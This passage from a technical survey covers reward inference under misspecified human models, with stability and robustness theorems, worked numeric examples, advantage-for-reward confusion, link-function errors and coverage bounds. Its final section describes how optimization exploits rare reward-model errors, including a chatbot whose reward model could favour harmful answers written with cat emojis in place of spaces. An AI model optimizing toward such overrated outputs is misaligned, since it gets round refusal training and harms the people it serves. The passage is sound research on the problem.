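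(c/2) ‖θ* − θ̂‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̂).

As in the derivation above, L(θ) equals the divergence D(θ) plus a constant. The right-hand side is therefore D(θ*) − D(θ̂), which is at most D(θ*) because a divergence is never negative. Multiplying by 2/c gives the theorem. If the human model is nearly right, the true reward fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting reward does. Because of the curvature, any reward that fits almost as well as the best one must be close to it.

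This version requires log-concavity only of the assumed model, while Hong and colleagues also require it of the person. Their proof is meant to cover finite samples, but its last step treats the recorded choices as if the person had made them under the inferred reward instead of the true one. The result for unlimited data doesn't depend on that step.

The bound's usefulness depends on c. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the better one. The curvature is 0.25 when the person is indifferent and 0.20 when the rewards differ by 1. It falls to 0.000017 when they differ by 11, because the person then almost always picks the better option, so their choices reveal very little about how much better it is.

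So if the learner must allow for differences as large as 11, the factor 2/c is about 120,000. Suppose a person chooses only between A and C, and chooses C by mistake once in a hundred times. The divergence is 0.054 and the squared reward error is 41, but the bound is about 6,500, which is more than the squared error between any two rewards in that range.

In problems with several steps, log-concavity can fail because the value of an action depends on the best way to continue after it, which can change with θ. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid where moving up from the centre is optimal if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who moves up could have either a low θ or a high one, and a slight bias might switch the learner's estimate from one to the other.

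They expect most natural biases to avoid this problem. They argue that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better will never make that person switch to vanilla. Their results with simulated and human demonstrators were broadly consistent with this.

Two corollaries apply the theorem to familiar biases. Both assume the maximum-entropy human model, with |A| actions and rewards between −R and R. If the person has false beliefs about how the environment responds to actions, then

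D ≤ 2|A| R Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and the assumed transition probabilities for any action. One such bias is the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over chance events. Hong and colleagues model it by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling. With n = 2, a person who faces a 70 percent chance of success believes it is 84 percent, and Δ is 0.29.

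For short-sightedness, where the person discounts at γ* and the learner assumes γ̂,

D ≤ 2|A| R |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*)).

In both cases the bound shrinks in proportion to the bias, but it can be very large even when the bias is small. With four actions and rewards up to 1, discounts of 0.90 and 0.89 give a bound of 7.3. A divergence that size would mean the person's choices are typically about 1,500 times more likely than the model predicts. Discounts of 0.99 and 0.98 give a bound of 400. The corollaries are evidence that better models of these biases lead to better rewards, but the bounds are too loose to estimate the error in a real case.

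### Which errors a human model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which biases do no damage, rather than bounding the damage from a given bias. The human model is a function f that turns a reward into a policy, and the actual person is another such function, g. If the true reward is R, the learner observes the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R̂ such that f(R̂) = g(R). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R. Equivalence can mean that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or only that they have the same optimal policies.

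The definition also requires that the model f pass the same test when it is correct, and that f be able to produce every policy that g can, so that the learner never observes behaviour its model rules out.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one instead of requiring the two to be equivalent. A model is ε-robust if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one, usually measured by STARC distance. For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, they prove that this holds exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for some reward within ε of the true one, so a bias is tolerable only if it affects behaviour as a small change in the reward would.

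*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on a similar condition for transfer. If a single nearby reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. This condition is hard for a real bias to meet.

A wrong temperature β meets the condition because it only rescales the reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error under which the Boltzmann-rational model always recovers the full ranking. The person's β may vary with their goals, as long as it is the same in every state. For the maximum-entropy model, the only such error is a wrong weight on randomness.

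The Boltzmann-rational model works for a much wider range of human behavior if the inferred reward only has to produce the right optimal policies. It is then enough that the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. The person can be careful in some states and careless in others, because the learner treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one.

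By contrast, the model of a perfectly optimal person is not robust to any error. It assumes the person takes exactly the optimal actions, so any departure from optimal behaviour changes which actions the learner infers are optimal.

In the long version of their work, Skalse and Abate explain why they expect new human models to tolerate errors about scale too. If a continuous model's predictions did not depend on the scale of the reward, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave them unchanged. The model would then predict the same behaviour for every reward as for a reward of zero. Any continuous model that predicts different behaviour for different rewards must therefore be sensitive to their scale, even though scale does not affect how a reward ranks policies.

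### Weak preferences

But because a Boltzmann-rational person responds to the scale of rewards, their choices become more random as rewards shrink, whatever the person prefers. A very small reward function and its negative therefore produce almost the same behaviour, so a slight change in behaviour can make one look like the other, even though the STARC distance between them is 1.

Skalse and Abate use this to derive a general result about perturbations, which are biases that never change the person's policy by more than some amount δ. The reward error stays below ε under all such perturbations if and only if the human model always maps rewards more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart. No continuous human model meets this condition for any δ above zero and any ε below 1. The theorem is also relevant to sampling error, because a learner that estimates a policy from a limited sample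 works from a slightly perturbed version of it.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the argument uses rewards very close to zero, which may be rare in practice. They show that restricting the learner to rewards of a fixed length doesn't help, because a reward can get its length from a part that has no effect on behaviour. In a choice between two options, the rewards (100.01, 100) and (100, 100.01) are both large, but subtracting 100 from every entry leaves two tiny rewards that favour opposite options.

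A limit on the part of the reward that does affect behaviour would work better. One such limit fixes the length of the canonical reward, which is what remains after removing shaping and redistribution. The Boltzmann-rational model then predicts different behaviour for any two rewards that rank policies differently. Canonical rewards of a fixed length form a closed and bounded set, so the predicted behaviours for two rewards a given distance apart can't be arbitrarily close, and a sufficiently small perturbation is harmless.

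The theorem therefore requires people's choices to be close to random throughout the environment. One near-tie among strong preferences isn't enough. In the three-action problem, swapping A and B changes the reward by a STARC distance of only 0.008, because the rest of the ranking depends on avoiding C.

### Errors about discounting and dynamics

In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that a learner with the wrong discount or transition probabilities cannot be sure of recovering the right optimal policies. Their 2024 results show that nearly correct values do not guarantee nearly correct optimal policies, contrary to what they had supposed. However small the error, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach at least 0.5. This holds for every human model whose predictions are unaffected by shaping (for the discount) or redistribution (for the transition probabilities), including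 all three standard models.

If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, it can infer the wrong reward. Suppose a person can take a loan that pays 980 now and costs 1,000 one step later. The person's discount factor is 0.98, so the loan is worth 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0 and they are indifferent to it. The learner assumes a factor of 0.99, under which the loan is worth 980 − 990 = −10. To explain why the person doesn't avoid the loan, the learner has to infer an extra reward worth 10 that doesn't exist.

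This loan is an example of potential shaping, with a score of 1,000 for the state of being in debt. A person who discounts at 0.98 behaves the same way whatever the score is, so the score cannot be inferred from their behaviour. The spurious reward is the score multiplied by the discount error, here 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. A loan a hundred times larger would raise the spurious reward to 1,000, enough to outweigh most other things the person cares about. Replacing the loan with a deposit, which costs 980 now and pays 1,000 later, reverses the sign of the spurious reward.

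The figure of 0.5 follows from comparing two such people. One has a true reward dominated by an enormous loan and the other by an enormous deposit, but otherwise they want the same things. Both discount at 0.98, so they behave identically and the learner infers the same reward for both. Measured with a discount of 0.99, however, their true rewards are almost 1 apart, so the inferred reward must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. Measuring with the person's own discount of 0.98 doesn't avoid this problem, because the learner can't use its model to detect loans that break even at 0.99.

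On Skalse and Abate's standard measure, a distance of 0.5 between two rewards corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. They describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning that the two rewards have almost nothing in common, which slightly overstates the difference. It is still a large error to get from a discount that is off by a hundredth, or by a millionth.

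Errors about dynamics work in the same way, with redistribution in place of shaping. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any move to the right, and another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one. On the slippery grid, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both rewards, so they lead to the same behaviour. On firm ground, going right is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. A learner that watches someone on slippery ground but assumes the ground is firm can't tell which reward the person has. The theorem applies even if the transition probabilities differ for only one action in one state.

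These results seem to contradict the corollaries of Hong and colleagues, in which a small discount error has a small effect. The limit R on the size of rewards partly explains the difference. If R is 1, a one-step loan is at most about 1, so a discount error of 0.01 creates a spurious reward of at most about 0.01. That is small, but it can still dominate if everything else the person cares about is worth even less.

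### Half a percentage point

The remaining disagreement shows up in a single choice between two options. Suppose the better option is worth 0.01 more. The human model, with β = 1, predicts that the person will choose it 50.25 percent of the time. Because of a slight bias, they actually choose it 49.75 percent of the time, so the learner infers that it is worth 0.01 less than the other option.

The squared parameter error is 0.02² = 0.0004. The divergence between the person and the model is about 0.00005, and with c close to 1/4, the stability theorem of Hong and colleagues bounds the squared error at 8 times that divergence, which is also 0.0004. The reward error is therefore exactly as large as the theorem allows. Although this error is tiny, the learner has reversed the person's preference. The STARC distance is 1, its maximum, which the perturbation theorem of Skalse and Abate shows can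 happen. The regret is 0.01, the largest possible in this example.

The table repeats the calculation for larger differences. In every row, the person picks the better option half a percentage point less often than the model predicts.

| True difference | Predicted choice of better option | Actual choice | Inferred difference | Parameter error | STARC distance | Regret | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
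| 0.01 | 50.25% | 49.75% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.6% | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.8% | 4.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parameter error grows as the preference gets stronger, while the STARC distance and the regret fall to zero. Both sets of theorems hold for this example, but they use different measures of error. In a choice between two options, the learner picks the wrong one only if the parameter error is at least as large as the true difference between them. A small parameter error therefore guarantees a small absolute regret, but it does not limit regret as a share of that difference.

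Absolute regret seems the more sensible measure when the stakes are low, but the learner can't always tell whether they are. Suppose the true difference is 1, and the person is so distracted that their real β is 0.01. Without bias they would choose the better option 50.25 percent of the time, and with the same slight bias they choose it 49.75 percent of the time. The data and the inferred reward are identical to those in the first row, but the regret is now 1 instead of 0.01. The stability theorem isn't violated, because a model that assumes β = 1 is badly wrong about this person, but the choices don't reveal that error. A wrong temperature doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it makes the absolute size of an inferred reward hard to interpret.

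Skalse and Abate have three objections to the positive result. First, two rewards can be close in parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders, as they do here. Second, Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a unique true reward if the human model were right, which is false in most real problems. Third, Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity, a condition that Skalse and Abate call opaque, holds in typical cases.

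Hong and colleagues concede that the uniqueness assumption is rather strong, and they warn that someone who relied on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it. They defend the uniqueness assumption by saying that it is a separate issue from sensitivity to a wrong model, but the two are closely connected. If the parameters can express potential shaping, some changes to θ do not affect predicted behaviour. The log-probability is flat in those directions, so no positive c exists. The stability theorem therefore cannot apply to the unrestricted rewards that Skalse and Abate study. It suits cases where an engineer already knows the form of the reward and needs to estimate only a few numbers, such as how much a person values reaching a goal compared with stopping early.

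The negative results are limited because they cover the worst case over all possible rewards. A single pair of rewards is enough to make a model count as non-robust, even if the learner would do well for almost every reward that people actually have. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest asking instead whether the error is small with high probability. They also note that ruling out some rewards can remove the problem. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so a mistake about it does no harm.

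Hong and colleagues give less weight to their instability theorem because it requires a contrived bias. That objection is weaker against the discount theorem, which requires only ordinary short-sightedness and an unusual reward. How unusual such a reward is must be settled empirically, but people face choices where a large loss now brings a slightly larger benefit later often enough that a learner shouldn't rule them out.

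*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that inferring rewards can be very brittle when the human model is wrong. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and training a system on those examples to infer reward from behaviour. A few choices with known stakes would distinguish the two people above. If the options differed by 5, the person who is nearly indifferent in the original choice would take the better one about 99 percent of the time, and the distracted person would do so only about half the time.

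## When a wrong reward still gives the right policy

The inferred reward affects regret only through the policy it leads to, so a learner can be badly wrong about what a person values and still do what the person would want. The reward of (50, 3, −2) for three actions led to the right policy by luck. Theorists have found several conditions under which this happens more reliably.

### When the best action is far ahead

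If the inferred reward is within e of the true reward for every state and action, no policy's return and no action value Q*(s, a) changes by more than e/(1 − γ). At worst, the error lowers the best action's value by e/(1 − γ) and raises another action's value by the same amount. So if the best action's value in every state exceeds every other action's by more than 2e/(1 − γ), that action is still best under the inferred reward, and regret is zero.

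Researchers call this lead the action gap. With a discount of 0.9 and an e of 0.05, the gap has to exceed 1.

The condition is hard to meet when later actions can repair a mistake. Suppose a robot in a corridor loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal ten steps away, and the discount is 0.99. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the trip, so the gap in value between the right step and the wrong one is about 1.8. The gap must exceed 2e/(1 − γ), which is 200e here, so the guarantee holds only if every reward is within about 0.009 of the truth.

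Few problems have a large gap in every state. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asks how often the gap is small. His analysis covers problems with two actions. It assumes that the gap lies between 0 and t in at most a share c·t^ζ of the situations that the best policy meets, so a large ζ means that close calls are rare. Let ε be the largest error in the learner's action values. The learner can choose wrongly only where the gap is at most 2ε, and each wrong choice then costs at most 2ε. Multiplying the cost by the share of such situations gives

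regret ≤ C × c × (2ε)^(1+ζ),

where C adds up the losses over time and allows for mistakes that lead to situations the best policy rarely meets. If ζ is 1, halving the value error cuts the bound to a quarter. If ζ is 0, the assumption rules nothing out, and the bound is proportional to ε, like the usual one.

Farahmand illustrates this with a random walk along a chain of 500 states, solved by an algorithm that improves its value estimates in rounds. After k rounds, the value error was roughly proportional to 0.95^k and the regret to 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the value error to a thirteenth of its original size and the regret to less than a hundredth. These errors come from unfinished computation, but the bound depends only on their size, so it also applies to a wrong reward, for which ε is at most e/(1 − γ).

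*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves a similar result for problems where an action's value falls off with its distance from the best action. Suppose the true reward for setting a heater to *a* degrees is −(*a* − 20)², and the inferred reward wrongly adds 0.2 for every degree. The learner sets the heater to 20.1, which gives a regret of 0.01. Doubling the error to 0.4 per degree moves the setting to 20.2 and quadruples the regret to 0.04.

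When the gap in value between the best action and the next best is small, an error in the reward model alone can make the learner choose the worse action, even if its long-run values are exact. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) constructs such a problem. One proposed remedy is to widen the gap. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) does this by changing the learning rule, without changing which action is best, and reports much better performance. This helps with errors in estimating values, but it can't correct a wrong reward, because it extends the lead of whichever action the inferred reward favours.

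### Errors that cancel

An error of any size can be harmless if the learner makes the same error when it infers the reward and when it plans with that reward.

Suppose a person takes action a in state s with probability p(a | s), and takes every action at least occasionally. The learner assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, with some β, some transition probabilities and some discount, all of which may be wrong. With unlimited data, it finds a reward R̂ whose action values Q̂ reproduce the observed probabilities:

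exp(β Q̂(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q̂(s, a′)) = p(a | s).

Taking logarithms gives

Q̂(s, a) = (1/β) log p(a | s) + v(s),

where v(s) is the same for every action in a state. A reward with these action values always exists. Pick any v, and let R̂(s, a) be Q̂(s, a) minus the discounted average of the highest Q̂ in the next state, using the assumed discount and transition probabilities. Changing v only adds potential shaping.

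The learner then plans with R̂ under the same assumptions. The values it maximizes are again Q̂, and the logarithm increases with p, so in every state it picks the action that the person takes most often. Planning under the same assumptions cancels any errors they introduced into R̂ during inference.

The regret is therefore the true return of the best policy minus the true return of always taking the person's most frequent action. R̂ doesn't appear in this difference, so the size of the reward error doesn't affect the regret. The regret comes only from mistakes the person makes more often than the right choice. It is zero if the person takes the best action most often in every state, the condition Skalse and Abate prove for the Boltzmann-rational model. They add that the person probably doesn't need to take every action, because most sensible algorithms would treat an unseen action as merely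 rare.

Occasional random choices therefore do no harm. Take the person who gets a reward of 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and −10 for a third option, and who is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 except for picking at random 3 percent of the time. Their average reward is 0.95 when they choose Boltzmann-rationally and −2.7 when they pick at random, or 0.84 overall. The plan always takes A and gets 1.0. But if habit leads the person to take B slightly more often than A, the plan always takes B and its regret is 0.1.

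A person's most frequent action can also be sensible for them but wrong for the learner. A traveller who sometimes misses connections may sensibly take the direct train, but a machine that never misses them should take the faster connecting route. Skalse and Abate exclude maximum-entropy behaviour from their guarantee because a person who behaves this way may take a suboptimal action more often than the optimal one.

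A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer a reward that is far too large and still choose correctly. Suppose a person can have 6 now or wait three steps for a prize worth 4. Their discount factor is 0.9, so the prize is worth 4 × 0.9³ = 2.92 to them now. With β = 1, they take the 6 about 96 percent of the time. The learner knows that the first option is worth 6 but assumes a discount factor of 0.5. To explain the same choices, it has to infer a prize of 2.92/0.5³ = 23.3, almost six times the true figure. When it plans with the same discount factor of 0.5, it also values the prize at 2.92 now and correctly takes the 6.

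Correcting only one of the two errors makes the policy worse. If an engineer learns that the true discount is 0.9 and plans with it but keeps the old reward, the prize seems to be worth 23.3 × 0.9³ = 17. The learner then waits for the prize and loses 3.08.

This cancellation requires the learner to plan with the wrong discount while the person judges the result with the right one. It doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a slightly wrong discount can make the inferred reward badly wrong, because their test applies one discount to both the inferred and the true reward.

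### Mistaking advantage for reward

Methods that learn from comparisons can also be wrong about what people are judging. In robotics and games, annotators often compare two short segments of behaviour. The standard human model assumes that they prefer the segment with more total reward, with logistic noise in their choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if people instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour.

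The two models make different predictions even in simple cases. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people are indifferent. But the second segment leaves the agent four steps further from the goal than the first, so most people would presumably prefer the first. In earlier work, the same group found that the shortfall model fitted a set of human preferences better.

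The shortfall of a single step is the negative of its advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s onwards. The best action has zero advantage, and every other action has a negative advantage. Both human models add up a number for each step and put the difference between the totals through a logistic function, so the same procedure can fit both. If people judge by shortfall, the procedure learns the advantage, and an engineer who believes the standard model then uses the advantage as a reward.

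Writing out the definition shows why this can be harmless:

A*(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)].

The terms inside the brackets are the true reward plus potential shaping, with V* as the potential. The average over next states is a redistribution. Neither the shaping nor the redistribution changes the ranking of policies in the same environment, so if the learner recovers the advantage exactly, the best policy stays the same.

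Knox and colleagues prove this more directly. The highest advantage in every state is zero, so the best possible return is also zero, and the learner can achieve it by always taking the action with the highest advantage in the current state. The discount therefore does not affect which policy is best.

They use this to reinterpret the training of chat assistants. Developers commonly treat each reply in a conversation as a separate one-step problem, effectively using a discount factor of zero, although a reply affects everything that follows. This would be hard to justify if the reward model scored only the immediate reward of each reply, but if it scores advantages, picking the highest-scoring reply is correct. This reinterpretation requires annotators to consider how the conversation would continue after each reply.

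Exact recovery is unrealistic, though, and one kind of error does serious damage. Comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal a constant added to every step. For the corridor robot, without discounting, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, bumping into a wall −1, and a step away −2. If the learned function adds 1.5 to each of these, it predicts exactly the same preferences. But the robot can now earn 0.5 per step forever by bumping into a wall, while walking to the goal ten steps away earns 15 and then ends, so the best policy under the learned function never reaches the goal.

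The remedy that Knox and colleagues study is to let segments in the data continue past the end of the task, with a reward of zero for each further step. Comparing these segments with others gives the learner information about the constant. They tested this on 30 random grid worlds, with simulated preferences based on the shortfall model and segments of three steps. When they used the learned function as a reward, the extra steps significantly improved performance at every data size except the smallest, 300 comparisons. When they skipped planning and simply took the highest-scoring action, the extra steps made almost no difference, as expected, because a constant can't change which score is highest. (The caption of their graph swaps the two methods, but their text and the theory both support this reading.)

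The extra steps moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. The researchers traced the remaining failures to loops, paths that return to where they started. If some loop has a positive total under the learned function, the agent avoids finishing the task so that it can keep collecting reward, and if every loop has a negative total, the agent finishes even when it should carry on. Over 1,080 learning runs, the sign of the best loop's total strongly predicted whether planning did better or worse than taking the highest-scoring action. In 90 small grid worlds, shifting the scores so that the highest in each state was exactly zero removed the difference between the two methods.

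Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is usually not disastrous once the data include the extra steps. They also warn that nobody yet knows what determines the sign of the loop totals, so an engineer can't tell in advance whether the agent will seek or avoid the end of a task. Because they programmed their simulated annotators to follow the shortfall model, the experiments measure how much harm the mistake would do but not how often real annotators cause it.

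### The wrong curve from reward to preference

Even a learner that is right about what people judge can be wrong about how the difference in reward between two options affects the probability that a person prefers one of them. Statisticians call this relationship a link function. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic curve, but a person who sometimes answers at random would have a flatter one.

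Economists and statisticians studied this problem decades before RLHF. *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ruud, 1983) covers choice models in which the assumed noise distribution is wrong. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) considers any outcome that depends on a weighted sum of features through an unknown curve. It proves that, under three conditions, fitting the wrong curve still recovers the weights up to a common multiplier.

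For comparisons, let d be the difference between two answers' features and w the true weights, so that the difference in reward is w·d. Suppose the learner tries some other weights v with a logistic curve. Comparisons with the same true reward difference have the same preference probability, so any variation in v·d among them doesn't help predict preferences. Because the logistic loss is convex, replacing each v·d with its average over those comparisons can't increase the expected loss. If that average is always proportional to w·d, the replacement is equivalent to using the weights kw for some number k. So for any weights the learner might try, some multiple of the true weights fits at least as well.

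One of the three conditions is that the loss is convex, which is true for the logistic model. Another is that the expected loss has a proper minimum. This fails if people never make mistakes, because increasing the weights then always improves the fit. The remaining condition is that the group averages are proportional to w·d. It holds if the feature differences have an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as a normal distribution centred on zero. Shuffling the order of the two answers isn't enough, because it makes d and −d equally common but doesn't make the distribution elliptical.

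Suppose one point of accuracy in an answer is worth 6, one point of friendliness is worth 2, and annotators choose at random in a fifth of comparisons. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the learner recovers the correct ratio of 3 to 1. But suppose each pair of answers differs by one point on only one of the two features. Annotators then choose the more accurate answer 89.8 percent of the time and the friendlier one 80.5 percent of the time. A logistic fit gives weights of 2.18 and 1.42, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The learner therefore picks two extra points of friendliness, worth 4, over one extra point of accuracy, worth 6, for a regret of 2.

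Recovering the reward weights up to a positive multiplier is enough for a learner that maximizes reward with no penalty. Under a KL penalty, the multiplier matters too. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, the starting policy gives each a probability of one half, and the penalty weight is 0.5. Training on the true reward raises the better answer's probability to 88 percent. If random answers from annotators halve the inferred reward, training on it raises that probability to only 73 percent.

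Kallus (2025) points out in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that this problem disappears if developers limit the KL divergence from the starting policy instead of fixing the penalty weight. Training on the halved reward then gives a penalty weight of 0.25, and the better answer again gets 88 percent.

Kallus also replaces the symmetry condition. His methods allow for an unknown curve and use comparisons among at least three answers to each prompt. If one answer beats a second by u, and the second beats a third by v, then the first must beat the third by u + v. If a distorted reward scale satisfies this rule for a wide enough range of u and v, it can differ from the true scale only by a multiplier.

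He tested how a wrong curve affects the policy, using 1,000 simulated comparisons and repeating the experiment 1,000 times. The true curve was an average of two logistic curves that he moved gradually apart. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods tested, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and assumes the Bradley-Terry curve. It did well when the true curve was logistic and got worse as the two curves separated. Every method had the same KL limit, which removes the effect of scale, so a wrong multiplier can't explain the decline. Flatter curves also make preferences noisier, which may explain some of the decline, but a method of his that estimates the curve from the data did best throughout.

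*Sign-SZPO* (2025) also warns that the loss from wrongly assuming the Bradley-Terry model may not be negligible. The classical theorems guarantee little for language models, because their reward models are neural networks rather than weighted sums of fixed features.

### What happens when the environment changes

A reward that is correct up to a positive multiplier ranks policies correctly in every environment. A uniform bound on the reward error also guarantees the right policy in a new environment if the action gaps there are large enough. The policy is less likely to stay right in a new environment if it was right only because errors cancelled or because an advantage function was mistaken for the reward, since both depend on how the original environment works.

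The learner that assumed a discount of 0.5 and inferred a prize of 23.3 chooses wrongly if the prize now arrives after one step instead of three. The prize's true value rises to 3.6, so the person should still take the 6. But the learner values the prize at 23.3 × 0.5 = 11.7, waits for it, and loses 2.4. The learner's reward and assumptions haven't changed, but its errors cancelled before only because the delay in planning matched the delay during inference.

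The advantage fails for a related reason. If the corridor robot has learned the advantages exactly, with no stray constant, and someone then blocks the corridor, the only way to the goal is a ten-step detour that begins by going back. The learned function still gives 0 for trying to move forwards, which used to bring the robot closer, and a negative score for moving back. Under this function, the highest possible return is zero, and the robot gets it by pushing against the barrier for ever. With a discount of 0.99, its true return is −100, compared with about −9.6 for the detour.

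Potential shaping is still harmless in any environment. It depends on the state that the robot actually reaches, so a shaped reward would penalize the robot for every step that leaves it in the same place. The learned function depends only on the state and the action, and its values reflect where each action led in the original corridor. A forward move there always led to the next square, so the two functions were indistinguishable from the data. The longer 2023 version of the paper by Knox and colleagues mentions better generalization to changed dynamics as one reason to learn a reward function, but an advantage function mistaken for a reward doesn't provide this benefit.

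Even a learner with the correct human model isn't guaranteed to find the best policy once the transition probabilities or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate prove this for all three standard human models.

For imitation, a false reward is acceptable if it helps to reproduce the person's behaviour. In the original environment, the learner with cancelling errors only imitates the person. It could have found the same policy without inferring a reward, by counting which action the person takes most often in each state, so its success there is no evidence that it has correctly inferred how much the person values the prize.

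Watching the same person in a second environment can provide such evidence. With the prize one step away, the learner predicts that the person will wait for it more than 99 percent of the time, but they do so about 8 percent of the time. The learner can also use the two sets of choices together to find the correct discount and prize value. If β is 1 and the first option is worth 6, the person's choices imply that the prize is worth 2.92 at a delay of three steps and 3.6 at a delay of one. The ratio of these values, 0.81, is the square of the discount, so the discount is 0.9 and the prize is worth 4.

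## When a small reward error gives a bad policy

An almost correct reward can still lead to a very bad policy. The inferred reward of (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) did so because it overrated C, the worst action. Optimization selects the action with the highest inferred reward, which may be high because the action is good or because the learner has overrated it.

### How optimization finds overrated actions

In a one-step problem, let a* be the best action and â the action with the highest inferred reward. Let e(a) be the inferred reward of an action minus its true reward r(a). Since â scores at least as highly as a*,

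r(a*) − r(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a*).

Regret is therefore at most the amount by which the learner overrates the action it picks, plus the amount by which it underrates the best one.

A learner that picks the answer with the highest inferred reward tends to pick one it has greatly overestimated, even if its errors average zero. Suppose it chooses among 1,000 answers whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its errors follow the same distribution independently. On average, the top-scoring answer has an inferred reward of 4.6, half of which is error. Its true value is therefore 2.3, while the best answer has a true value of 3.2. With a million answers, these true values rise to 3.4 and 4.9, and the regret grows from 0.95 to 1.42, although the typical error is the same.

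Here the learner is equally unreliable about every answer, so a high score is still good evidence of a good answer. In the three-action problem, by contrast, all of the reward error is on the action with the least data.

### The square-root bound

Let μ(a) be the share of the training data in which action a appears, and m the mean squared error over those data. Each action adds μ(a)e(a)² to m, so

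μ(a*)e(a*)² + μ(â)e(â)² ≤ m.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it follows that

regret ≤ √(K m), with K = 1/μ(a*) + 1/μ(â).

The coverage coefficient K is large if either action is rare in the data. In the three-action problem, A makes up half the data and C a millionth, so K is about a million. With a mean squared error of 0.000123, the bound is 11.1. The actual regret is 11, and the remaining 0.1 is the margin by which C's inferred reward exceeds A's.

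Bringing that bound down to 0.1 without better coverage would require a mean squared error about 12,000 times smaller.

Since nobody knows in advance which action the learner will pick, a general guarantee has to allow for the rarest one it might pick. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for problems with many prompts. For each prompt, it takes the rarest answer that any candidate reward function could rank first. K is the average, across prompts, of one over that answer's probability. Regret is then at most 2√((K − 1)m), where m excludes any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. For the three actions, this bound is 22.2, twice the actual regret.

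They also analyse a pessimistic learner, which subtracts √m × √(1/μ(a) − 1) from the inferred reward of each action. This lowers C's score from 1.1 to −10.0 but A's only from 1.0 to 0.99, so the learner takes A. The guarantee now depends only on how well the data cover the best action, and the regret bound falls from 22.2 to 0.022. But the engineer has to know how common each action is in the data and an upper limit on m. In this example, the limit could be 100 times too low and the learner would still avoid C. A wrong human model makes that limit hard to set, because errors in the labels don't show up in the measured error.

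### Data that permit a bad policy

In a summary of their paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) use the term error-regret mismatch for a reward model with a low training error whose optimal policy has high regret. They ask which training data rule this out. For a given error limit ε and regret limit L, they call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average absolute error of at most ε leads to a normalized regret below L. They measure the error as a share of the range of true rewards.

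Their positive result is that any data distribution that includes every state and action is safe if ε is small enough. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (smallest μ) × L,

where the smallest μ is the data share of the rarest state-action pair. They show that this threshold is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

In a one-step problem with no discounting, the threshold is the smallest μ times L/√2. For the three actions, the average error must be below 0.7 millionths of the reward range to guarantee anything better than the worst possible regret. The true cutoff is one millionth, the error at which C's inferred reward first ties with A's. The harmful reward's average error is 1.01 millionths, just above that cutoff.

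A language model can produce so many different replies that some have far less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in the data. No realistic amount of training can then make the reward error as small as required.

The negative results fix ε in advance. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the situations it reaches make up less than a share ε of the data. The learned reward could then match the true reward everywhere except in those situations, where it equals the true reward's maximum. Its average error is below ε because so little of the data is affected, but the bad policy is optimal under it because that policy gets the highest possible reward at every step.

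Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. It could answer such a request in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. The training data will contain few harmful answers in that style, so a reward model could give them high reward with almost no effect on its training error.

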